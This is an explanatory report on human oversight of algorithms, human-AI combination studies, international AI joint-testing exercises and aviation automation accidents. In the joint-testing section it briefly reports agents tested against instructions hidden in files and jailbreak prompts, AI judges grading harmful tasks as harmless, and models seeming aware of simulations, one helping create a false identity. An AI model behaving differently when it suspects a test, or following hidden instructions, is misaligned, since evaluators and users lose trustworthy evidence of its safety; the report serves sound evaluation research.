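Many governments let algorithms advise on bail, benefits or child protection if a person makes the final decision. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on such oversight. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 emphasize that the person may depart from the algorithm's advice, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore make flawed systems look acceptable.

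Some of the evidence on people's abilities comes from real-world use of algorithms. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Judges in several American jurisdictions frequently overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

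The police example is the clearer of the two, because a face match is either right or wrong. A judge who detains someone with a low risk score may be weighing something the score leaves out, and Green accepts that these tools omit factors judges must consider. That would not excuse the racial disparity. Green also cites a contrary study from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The reviewers of default judgments also caught most of their assistant's mistakes. The evidence therefore supports Green's view that nobody should assume people can oversee algorithms, but not the stronger claim that they can't.

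Green's claim about legitimacy would hold even if reviewers improved. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, when sentencing. The court relied on judges' discretion to guard against the program's errors, and upheld the sentence before it because the lower court would have imposed it without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because there is no reason to use a score that is not allowed to change any sentence when it can improve sentencing only by changing some.

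Reviewers can also draw blame away from the people who chose the system. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false face match, the companies behind the software and the police chief all blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

These cases show officials using a human reviewer to defend a system, but not that they would have rejected the system if they could not have pointed to a reviewer. In-Mind reports growing evidence that people feel more comfortable with AI in high-risk settings when a human is involved. This makes Green's claim plausible, but it doesn't show that such comfort determines whether an agency buys a system.

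A reviewer can also do some good inside a bad system. Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that 93% of its fully automatic accusations were wrong, compared with 44% where a person had reviewed the case. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. If the reviewers did cause the improvement, they prevented a great deal of harm, but nearly half of the accusations they approved were still wrong. Green would say that the agency should not have used the program at all.

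### Making institutions prove that oversight works

Green proposes requiring an agency to justify the whole arrangement in a written report before using it, rather than removing the reviewer and letting the algorithm decide. The agency would first have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision, given how much individual judgment the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. It would then have to show by experiment that people can oversee this algorithm, testing laypeople in a laboratory and then practitioners. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments may not use until the city council approves it.

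Green's rule puts the burden of proof on the institution that wants to use the algorithm, which seems right when a regulator is relaxing its other requirements because a human will check the output. But if the algorithm would make fewer harmful errors than the people now doing the work, some avoidable errors will continue while the institution gathers its proof. So the rule is safest where the existing arrangement is tolerable.

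Laboratory experiments may also overstate how well reviewers perform. The radiologists in the study by Evans and colleagues missed far more cancers in their normal work than in a laboratory. Green asks agencies to keep monitoring reviewers after adoption, for example by tracking their overrides. Seeded errors would be a better test, and an engine base's regulator could require them without a city council vote.

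Mitchell and colleagues share Green's doubts about nominal oversight but place more responsibility on developers and employers. They want developers to build pauses into an agent's work at important moments, and employers to rotate overseers, teach them to recognise fatigue and preserve their skills. These proposals are compatible with Green's, since an organisation could adopt them and then have to show that they raised the detection rate.

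### Does a less accurate reviewer make a better system worse?

If an AI is more accurate than its reviewer, it must be right more often than the reviewer when they disagree. A reviewer who can't tell which disagreements they are right about will therefore do more harm than good by overriding the AI. On this argument, the organisation should take away the reviewer's power to override, or do without the reviewer.

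The best-known evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured each comparison using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average performances in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

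The average combines losses and gains. The combination did worse than the AI when the AI alone was better than the person alone (*g* = −0.54), but did better than both when the person was better (*g* = 0.46). Combinations also lost performance in tasks that required a choice between fixed options, while tasks such as writing showed an average gain too small to distinguish from zero.

One of the studies Vaccaro and colleagues included used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right in 73% of cases, people in 55%, and the two together in 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was again right in 73%, but people were right in 81% and the combination in 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

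The technology in these experiments is now outdated, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall gain or loss. But the loss has reappeared with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine newer studies, and by October 2026 the agents had gathered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person alone or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the agents may have introduced errors.

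*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports a more favourable result. People working with the language model GPT-4o outperformed the model alone, and they improved on their own unaided results even on questions the model couldn't solve by itself. However, solving problems with an AI's help is different from approving its finished answers, so this is only indirect evidence about reviewers.

The experiments may also have given people little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers from the 2024 analysis. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten studies gave feedback. Their average result was slightly positive (*g* = 0.12) and the other studies' average was slightly negative (*g* = −0.17),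 though neither differed clearly from zero. When people got no feedback, explanations from the AI were associated with a clear loss (*g* = −0.31).

None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain this. Feedback is also hard to get in safety work, though seeded errors and physical tests can provide some.

### Disagreement without an override

Even if the reviewer never learns which disagreements to trust, the argument only counts against letting them override the AI. In-Mind's imaginary diagnostic program is right for 90% of patients, and the doctors in the same example are right for 80%. If the program and the doctors each judge 1,000 patients to be ill or well, and make their mistakes independently, they disagree about roughly 260 patients. The program is right for about 180 of these and the doctors for about 80.

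Now suppose that the hospital instead orders a reliable test for all 260 patients on whom the doctors and the program disagree. Only the 20 patients whom both got wrong remain misdiagnosed. The doctors, though less accurate than the program, have helped to remove 80 of the program's 100 errors. The redesigned engine inspection works the same way, because the workshop tests every disputed blade.

This depends heavily on the two making different mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, 80 patients remain misdiagnosed instead of 20. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that human and machine judgments may be correlated because both rely on the same literature, data or conventional assumptions. Some decisions also leave no time for a test, so either the human's or the machine's decision has to take priority. For instance, pilots must normally follow a collision-avoidance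 system's commands.

### Unfamiliar conditions and the power to stop

Tests usually measure an AI's accuracy within its *operational domain*, the conditions its makers designed and tested it for. Outside those conditions, the AI may no longer be more accurate than a human reviewer. The reviewer may also know something that the system cannot take into account. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a program that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. A doctor whose patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions can correct the estimate without being better than the program at estimating risk.

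It is less clear that people cope well with changes in conditions that nobody has pointed out. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study of three difficult tasks in which people working with an AI did no better than the AI alone on cases unlike its training data. Few physicians in the heart-sound trial recognised that their AI had broken down. An organisation that expects its reviewers to notice unfamiliar conditions should therefore test whether they do.

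Stopping work is easier for a reviewer than correcting it. An inspector needs only a reasonable suspicion to halt a batch of blades, since a false alarm just causes a delay. But this is true only where stopping is safe. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Operators who thought there was too much water shut off pumps that had started automatically, and about a third of the uranium core melted.

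### Who takes the blame

Some people want a reviewer so that somebody will answer for mistakes. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how the nearest human operator can take the blame for an accident over which they had limited control. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

Three Mile Island is one of Elish's examples. The operators' actions did make the accident worse, but no control room instrument directly showed the cooling water level, and managers had ignored a recurring problem with the filters. Early news reports still focused on human error.

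The same pattern occurred in 2018, when a self-driving Uber car killed a woman pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Video showed the driver looking down before the crash. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in automatic braking was disabled while Uber's system was driving.

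Elish doesn't think every automated system produces a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and the blame fell on the manufacturer. The operators could not have seen the fault, and investigators had spent months studying the causes before the public heard of the accidents. Elish chose a few well-known cases and studied mainly how the press and public assigned blame, so the cases can't show how often operators are blamed unfairly or how courts would decide.

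Formal proceedings can follow the same pattern. In 2017, the American destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship, killing ten sailors. The destroyer's new navigation system let helmsmen transfer steering control without realising it, and showed which station had control in very small type. Crootof and colleagues report that the Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to install a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

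A reviewer's signature can make someone answerable without improving safety. It can reduce safety if the organisation punishes the signer and leaves the system unchanged. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that human review often fails for reasons outside the reviewer's control, and that the law should take this into account when it assigns responsibility. At the engine base, the inspector should be held responsible for ignoring a visible crack, but the managers should be held responsible for allowing only 28.8 seconds to find it.

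### What the person is there to do

Crootof and colleagues, who are law professors, think policymakers often add a human without deciding what the human is for. They distinguish nine roles, and one person may have several.

| Role | Purpose | At the engine base |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors and bias, or adapt a decision to the circumstances | Disputing a wrong reading |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Halting a batch |
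| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision | Telling the airline why a blade failed |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the people affected | Hardly relevant to a blade |
| Accountability | Bear responsibility | Signing the record |
| Stand-in | Show that someone has done something about the risk | Appearing in the safety manual |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Limiting how many blades leave each day |
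| "Warm body" | Preserve a human job | Keeping the post |
| Interface | Connect the system with its users | Passing the results to the workshop |

The three arguments against human review apply mostly to the reviewer's role in correcting errors. A judge may have good reason to hear a defendant in person even if an algorithm predicts reoffending better, because the defendant is owed a hearing and an explanation. That reason hardly applies in an engine workshop, where the main reasons to keep an inspector are to correct errors and to stop the work.

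Crootof and colleagues warn that people who want to protect jobs often present the worker as someone who corrects errors. They recommend that regulators, or the companies that build and use these systems, state each person's role openly. If an inspector's role is to stop a failing system, for example, the base could test this by feeding the AI out-of-focus images and timing how long the inspector takes to halt it.

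## Joint testing and what makes its results comparable

An engine maintenance base that feeds its AI out-of-focus images and times the inspector's response learns only how one inspector performs with one camera and one workload. Another airline considering the same software needs to know how much of that result would apply in its own workshop. Someone has to repeat the test elsewhere, and keep it similar enough that a difference in the results can be attributed to the workshops rather than to the test.

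### Forms of joint testing

Joint testing can mean anything from five laboratories running one experiment to a regulator accepting a certificate from abroad, and these arrangements produce different kinds of evidence.

| Form | Example | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same test in several laboratories | Five bases run the same software on the same images | How much the result depends on who runs the test | Whether the images resemble daily work |
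| Pooled operating data | Airlines combine their records of cracks that turned up after approval | How often rare failures happen in use | Why they happen, if the bases work or keep records differently |
| Shared test site | Inspectors from several airlines take turns in one workshop | How different people perform in the same conditions | How they perform in their own workshops |
| Peer review between operators | Inspectors from one airline spend a week watching another's | Whether staff follow the written procedure | An error rate |
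| Joint review by regulators | Several authorities examine the maker's evidence together | Whether the case for safety has gaps | How well the system performs, unless they order new tests |
| Accepting another body's results | One authority relies on another's approval | Nothing new, though it saves a repeat test | Whether the result holds in local conditions |

Pooled operating data are the best source of information on rare failures. If a base re-examines 3,000 approved blades and finds no missed cracks, the 3/n rule for seeded errors gives a 95% upper bound of 0.1% on its rate of missed cracks. Pooling ten bases with the same record lowers the bound to 0.01%, provided the bases work alike and look equally hard for their mistakes. A base that never re-examines approved blades will also report no missed cracks, and including its data will make the pooled record look better than it should.

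Testing at a shared site removes differences in equipment and surroundings. Shared sites include the Halden simulator in Norway, where researchers watch reactor crews handle simulated accidents, and the UK's AI Airlock, where makers of medical AI try out products under the regulator's supervision. A joint review, like the one that authorities from several countries made of the Boeing 737 MAX, can uncover an untested assumption, but the reviewers work largely from documents that others wrote.

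Accepting another body's results is reasonable if the operational domains match. For example, an approval based on engines flown over dry land is weak evidence about engines that fly through salt air every day.

The rest of this section is mostly about running the same test in several laboratories, because this lets the organisers calculate how much a result depends on who obtained it.

### What the protocol has to fix

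The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) brings together government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines a protocol as "the full set of operational procedures carried out during an evaluation". If the test includes human reviewers, the organisers need to settle at least the following before anyone starts:

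- the exact version of the system, its settings, and the company that hosts it
- the tasks, and the order in which reviewers see them
- the operational domain, such as the engine types, cameras and lighting
- the scoring rules, who or what applies them, and how to count cases that nobody can score
- the number of times each laboratory runs each task
- the stopping rules, both for halting an unsafe test and for ending data collection
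- the reviewers' training and experience, their cases per shift, and their other duties

Keeping the system version the same across tests is difficult. NAAIMES warns that two hosting companies may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. A model's answers can also vary from run to run, even at a *temperature* of zero, the setting that should always select the most likely output.

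As with seeded errors, the laboratories must set the stopping rules in advance. The network recommends *preregistration*, in which the testers write down and approve the plan before collecting data.

The reviewers' conditions are probably the easiest item to overlook. If one base gives its inspectors 28.8 seconds per image and another gives them 100, the two bases' detection rates will differ even with identical software and images. A reader who doesn't know about the time limits may attribute the difference to the software.

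Whether every laboratory should test under the same conditions depends on the purpose of the test. NAAIMES calls for the same scoring everywhere but allows testers to give each model different instructions to find out the best it can do. Similarly, to compare two versions of the software, the bases should all give human reviewers the same time per image. To learn how well each base protects its passengers, they should keep to their normal routines and record them.

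### How far apart two laboratories can be

Laboratories get different results even with a good protocol. They have long used the method in the international standard ISO 5725 to measure how much their results differ for quantities such as the sulphur content of coal. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2025) describes the basic experiment, in which each laboratory measures the same sample several times. *Repeatability* concerns the variation among one laboratory's own results, and *reproducibility* concerns the variation among results from different laboratories.

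Suppose several engine bases measure the detection rate of an inspector working with the same AI. From one run to the next, results at a single base have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The bases' long-run averages differ from each other with a standard deviation of 4 points. The two sources of variation are independent, so their squares add, and a single result from any one base has a standard deviation of

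√(2² + 4²) = √20 ≈ 4.5 points

The difference between two bases' results includes this variation from each base, so its standard deviation is √2 times as large, or about 6.3 points. About 95% of such differences will fall within 1.96 standard deviations of zero. Since 1.96 × √2 is roughly 2.8, the standard's *reproducibility limit* is 2.8 times the unrounded figure of 4.47, or about 12.5 points. Detection rates of 70% and 60% at two bases may therefore differ only by chance. Two runs at the same base should rarely differ by more than 2.8 × 2, or 5.6 points.

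Averaging ten runs at each base lowers the limit only from 12.5 points to about 11.3, because the differences between bases remain. If the bases instead find out why their results differ and reduce the standard deviation between bases from 4 points to 1, the limit for single runs falls to about 6.3.

The published margin of error usually covers only some of the reasons test results can differ. The Canadian AI Safety Institute gives an example in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's industry department (ISED). A model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may be no better. That interval accounts for the variation expected from a different set of similar questions, but not for differences between laboratories.

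Measuring the variation between laboratories also requires a fair number of them. If three laboratories' averages have a standard deviation of 4 points, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 2 to 25 points.

### The first exercise: one model, three scores

The network has run three joint exercises. The US, UK and Singapore institutes carried out the first in October and November 2024, when the group was still called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). Each institute tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on two public question sets. One consists of school maths problems. The other is a reading test that includes questions with no answer, to see whether the model makes one up.

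| Institute | Maths, at first | Maths, after corrections | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5% |
| UK | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3% |
| US | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7% |
| Standard deviation between institutes | 3.4 points | 0.9 points | 4.7 points |

On the maths problems, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the US used the same examples. When the scores differed by 6.5 points, the teams compared code and transcripts. They traced the gap to how each institute's program extracted the final answer from the model's text, and to limits on output length. Singapore's score then rose by 6.3 points, although the model had not changed. The UK and US had reported margins of 0.6 and 0.5 points, less than a tenth of the original gap.

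The reading scores differed because the institutes had deliberately written different instructions, not because of a similar mistake. The US asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining its prompt, while the others gave basic instructions. The scores of 73.3% and 82.7% therefore measure different things. The first matters to an airline that will use a system as delivered, and the second to a regulator who wants to know what a system is capable of.

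The US institute also tested the model in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, though the worked examples were always in English.

### The second exercise: ten languages

The network's second exercise, published in February 2025, tested how well a model's safeguards hold up outside English. According to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), Singapore ran the tests on two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Institutes from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the UK also took part. The participants translated over 6,000 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime, and *jailbreaking* (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards).

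Human graders found more than 80% of one model's responses acceptable, and more than 60% of the other's. Safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and weakest against jailbreaking. A third model, acting as an *AI judge*, graded the same responses. Vij and colleagues considered it promising as a baseline, but concluded that people still need to check its grading, especially where a response mixes warnings with harmful content.

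This design makes it hard to compare languages. Each institute graded between one and three languages, so if the scores for Korean and French differ, the cause could be the model or the graders. Some graders also changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again, so grading was not fully repeatable even within a single laboratory. Japan and Australia reran the Japanese and Mandarin tests on slightly different computing set-ups, which allowed a direct comparison between sites for two of the ten languages. The main results came from one run per language.

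### The third exercise: agents and AI judges

In the third exercise, which the network published in July 2025, the institutes moved from testing chat to testing agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands of work.

Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as file readers and payment systems. An agent passed if it refused a malicious task, ignored a malicious instruction hidden in a file, or completed an ordinary task safely. The larger agent, Model A, passed between 33% and 57% of tasks depending on the language, averaging 46%. Model B passed between 14% and 35%, averaging 23%. With 156 tasks and one run, a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, not counting differences between laboratories.

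Some failures were not dangerous, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not use the tools. Some passes may also have come from incompetence. Model B did better in Farsi than in English when an attacker had hidden instructions in ordinary tasks, but the Canadian team, which graded the Farsi results, suspected that the agent was just worse at following instructions in Farsi. The team expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable, which is a good reason to record the system version with every result.

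Two other models served as AI judges. According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, one judge disagreed with the human graders in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%. In most languages the judges were more lenient than people. For instance, when one agent was asked to move money out of stolen accounts, the judges classed the task as harmless. In another case, a judge recorded an "outright refusal" even though it had noted that the agent had begun a harmful task.

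Disagreements between an AI judge and human reviewers partly cancel out if the AI is sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient. If they all went in one direction, a 23% disagreement rate would move the pass rate by 23 percentage points. Two laboratories could then report very different scores for identical behaviour because one used human reviewers and the other an AI judge.

Human graders also differed, with some forcing every case into pass or fail and others more readily marking a case as impossible to assess. The teams disagreed over whether it is safe for an agent to send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. The Canadian analysis gives Model A's baseline pass rate in English as 57%, while the French analysis gives 60%, perhaps because the teams treated unassessable cases differently.

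In the cybersecurity strand, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models, E and F, on two public sets of hacking puzzles. With the standard prompt and a temperature of 1.0, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on the easier set, Intercode, and Model F in 56.5%. On the harder set, Cybench, their success rates were 10.5% and 8.2%. After the institutes checked that their set-ups were consistent, each varied different settings, so most of this strand compared settings rather than laboratories. The choice of puzzle set affected success far more than any setting.

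The agents had ten attempts at each puzzle. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles in some attempts but not others, and Model E did so for 39. With only one attempt per puzzle, the result would have depended on luck for about half the puzzles. Seah and colleagues found that the uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off, which gives future testers a rough idea of how many runs they need.

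### What the exercises left out

All three exercises tested models and did not measure any reviewer's detection rate under normal working conditions. People translated the prompts and graded the results afterwards, without the time pressure of a shift or the chance to stop the agent before it acted. No aircraft, patient or reactor depended on the outcome, and the tools in the fraud tests only simulated their effects.

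The network's best-practice document, completed for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, has a similar scope. It covers automated tests of models on existing question sets. It recommends that testers run several trials per question, report the uncertainty, keep full logs, and check AI judges' grades against human grades on a representative sample. It does not cover agents, the interpretation of results, or studies of how much an AI helps people with a task. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members will work on further guidance, particularly on agents.

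Much of this advice would help an engine base test its software, particularly on logs and repeated trials, but it doesn't cover the inspectors.

### Does agreement confirm a result?

The usual argument for joint testing is that several laboratories are unlikely to make the same mistake. The first exercise supports this. Singapore's maths score was more than six points too low, and the institutes discovered the error because the other two had scored the same model higher.

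The argument fails for mistakes that the laboratories share. The instructions for one Intercode puzzle were to read "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py". Seah and colleagues blame this misprint for four failures in ten attempts. In another puzzle, both agents failed all ten times, at least sometimes because the test environment could not download a file that opened normally in a web browser. Comparing scores won't expose such faults, because every laboratory that uses the same puzzle in the same environment will tend to underrate the agent. The analysts found these two faults by reading transcripts.

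ISO 5725 distinguishes *precision*, which is how closely results agree with each other, from *trueness*, which is how close their average is to the true or accepted value. In a joint test, a fault shared by the laboratories reduces trueness without reducing precision, so agreement between them is evidence of precision only.

Suppose each of five laboratories has a 20% chance of missing a certain weakness in the engine AI. If their misses are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. Now suppose half of each laboratory's 20% comes from a shared cause, namely a 10% chance that the common set of images contains no example of the weakness, in which case all five miss it. The chance that they all miss it is then just over 10%, and adding another hundred laboratories would not bring it below 10%. This is called a common-cause failure. A shared vendor or tool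 can also cause one. For example, if all five bases bought the same camera and it can't show cracks under a coating, all five will miss those cracks.

A strict protocol can make shared errors more likely. Laboratories that use the same images, software and camera will agree more closely, but a fault in any of these can affect all their results. In the cybersecurity strand, for example, the institutes all used a version of Cybench that a US government centre had prepared.

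The best solution is probably to split the test. Each base could run half of it on shared images, to see whether the bases get the same results from the same material, and the other half on blades from its own engines, using its own camera. All the bases would use the same definition of a crack and the same scoring rules. A workshop should also cut some of the blades open to provide a reference value. The third exercise took a small step in this direction when Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, with their own tools, instead of adapting public ones.

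Adding signatories to the final report does not make up for a lack of independent data. The detailed cybersecurity results show that higher temperatures reduced Model E's performance and left Model F's largely unchanged. The report's list of key findings swaps the two models, and UK AISI's summary repeats the swap.

### Secrecy, cost and familiar tests

Organisations have reasons not to share the information a joint test needs. An airline may not want its competitors or passengers to know how many cracks its inspectors miss, and a software maker may not want its product's weaknesses published. In the second and third exercises, the network therefore hid which results belonged to which model. That was acceptable for studying methods, but customers could not have used the results to choose between the products.

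ISED recommends openness by default, with different levels of detail for different readers. The public would get the purpose, the method, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. Governments and other trusted bodies could see sensitive material, and developers would get the details they need to fix a fault. For the engine bases, a neutral body could hold each airline's results, publish the combined figures and the variation between bases, and tell each airline privately how its results compare.

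Time is a bigger obstacle when people are part of the test. To measure a detection rate near 60% with a standard deviation of 2 points, a base needs about 600 seeded errors, which takes 60 working days at ten a day. Five bases would need 300 inspector-days. Cutting the test to 15 days per base would raise the within-base standard deviation from 2 points to 4, but the reproducibility limit only from 12.5 points to about 16. With 3,000 seeded errors in total, using 150 at each of 20 bases would estimate the average detection rate better than using 600 at each of five, with a standard error of about 1.3 points instead of 2, though setting up 15 more bases would take extra work.

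For automated tests, NAAIMES suggests starting with small runs to catch bugs before doing a full one. It acknowledges that nobody has settled which of its recommendations a laboratory with little money should follow first. UK AISI reports that France's institute advises testers to first ask what decision the result will inform and which results would change it.

A test becomes less reliable with repeated use. Once its questions are public, developers may train later models on them, on purpose or by accident, and those models will score higher without being better at the task. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (Tiedrich, 2026) lists inflated scores of this general kind, and test conditions unlike real ones, among the reasons tests often fail to predict performance in use. ISED proposes keeping part of each question set secret and comparing scores on the two parts. A model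 that does much better on the public part was probably trained on it. The secret part has to be large, because a developer can use the published questions to generate similar ones for training.

Keeping test questions secret also prevents outsiders from finding misprints in them, so a trusted body that holds the questions needs to let somebody independent check them.

Testers can also fit a test to a system. If a laboratory rewrites its instructions until a model scores well, the score partly reflects the laboratory's persistence. According to NAAIMES, one of the most consequential mistakes is adjusting a test on the same questions that provide the final score. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for adjustments and keeping the rest for the reported result. An engine base that tries out selection rules or alarm limits on past AI errors should likewise set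 some of those errors aside.

Some systems may also behave differently when the situation looks like a test. In the English fraud and leakage tasks, graders noticed at least two cases in which Model A seemed aware of being in a simulation, and five for Model B. One agent helped create a false identity while advising people to use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". More realistic tools would reduce the problem, but NAAIMES warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

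### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, a group of governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which concerns frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose systems). Its text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits developers to support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signers also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, so that others can compare them, and to create a public repository that could hold test methods and results.

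The commitment on incidents is looser. The signers promise in general terms to share information, report incidents and give early warning. For serious cyber incidents and losses of control over AI, they recognise the value of stronger reporting arrangements and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

The Dutch government lists nine states and nine companies as signers of the Paris Call, including the UK, Japan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counts six countries and ten companies, and notes that the text sets no shared risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A specialist program that looks for cracks in engine blades would fall outside the Call unless its maker built it on a frontier model.

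## Aviation: testing assumptions about pilots and controllers

The Paris Call leaves most software for aircraft and workshops to aviation's own regulators, who have decades of experience with machines that give commands or move the controls while a person can overrule them. In 2002, a crew flying over Germany overrode a machine's correct command. The crews in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 failed to override a machine that was wrongly moving the controls. Neither case involved machine learning, but both depended on assumptions about people that regulators also make when they approve AI.

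### Überlingen: following the controller

Late on 1 July 2002, a DHL cargo Boeing and a Russian Tupolev carrying dozens of schoolchildren were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had TCAS, a system that tracks nearby aircraft by radio and issues a command to climb or descend if it predicts a collision. When two aircraft with TCAS are on a collision course, their units coordinate so that one crew gets the command to climb and the other to descend.

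One controller in Zurich was working two stations while a colleague rested, a practice their employer tolerated at night. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict warning on the controller's screen and disrupted the phone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but couldn't get through to Zurich. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute in its 2004 report.

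| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller doesn't take it in |
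| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide, killing all 71 people on board |

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was signalling a climb, and the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The captain's reply was consistent with their operations manual, in which controllers' instructions came first and TCAS was an additional aid. The BFU blamed the Tupolev crew's manoeuvre and the controller's late instruction, but also the contradictory rules and the staffing in Zurich.

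In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation, stated explicitly that pilots must follow a TCAS command even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. TCAS updates its data on nearby aircraft about once a second, faster than a controller's radar. The controller also can't normally see which commands TCAS has issued to each crew, and may unknowingly send one aircraft in the same direction as the other.

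The rule requires both crews to take their commands from the same source, because the coordination fails if each crew decides for itself whether to follow TCAS or the controller. This reason holds even if TCAS isn't better than a controller in general, and a controller may still have more information about the wider traffic. The Tupolev's crew could override TCAS, but they had no way to find out in 36 seconds that the controller was wrong.

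TCAS is also designed on the assumption that pilots will start to respond to a first command within five seconds. A later version is better at detecting when one aircraft is moving the wrong way and at reversing the commands. Airbus also developed an autopilot mode that flies the commands while the pilots watch, which moves them from "in the loop" to "on the loop".

### The 737 MAX: four seconds to react

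The 737 MAX had a function called MCAS that pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing added it to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s at steep angles. MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle of the airflow, so a single false reading could activate it.

Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that the pilots would deal with such a fault. According to a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Boeing expected pilots to recognise the unwanted movement readily, pull against it, correct the trim, and use a memorised procedure if necessary. The guidance assumed a response within four seconds, according to the US House transportation committee's final report in 2020. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the outcome catastrophic.

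The difference mattered because MCAS moved the stabiliser by about 0.27 degrees a second, up to 2.5 degrees at a time. After four seconds the stabiliser would have moved about 1.1 degrees, and after ten it would have reached the limit. If the pilots corrected the trim and then stopped, MCAS could start again five seconds later.

Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by triggering the stabiliser movement directly. The NTSB pointed out that these tests left out the false sensor reading that would cause the movement in practice, and the other alerts that reading would set off. The pilots in the simulator therefore had an easier problem than the crews later faced.

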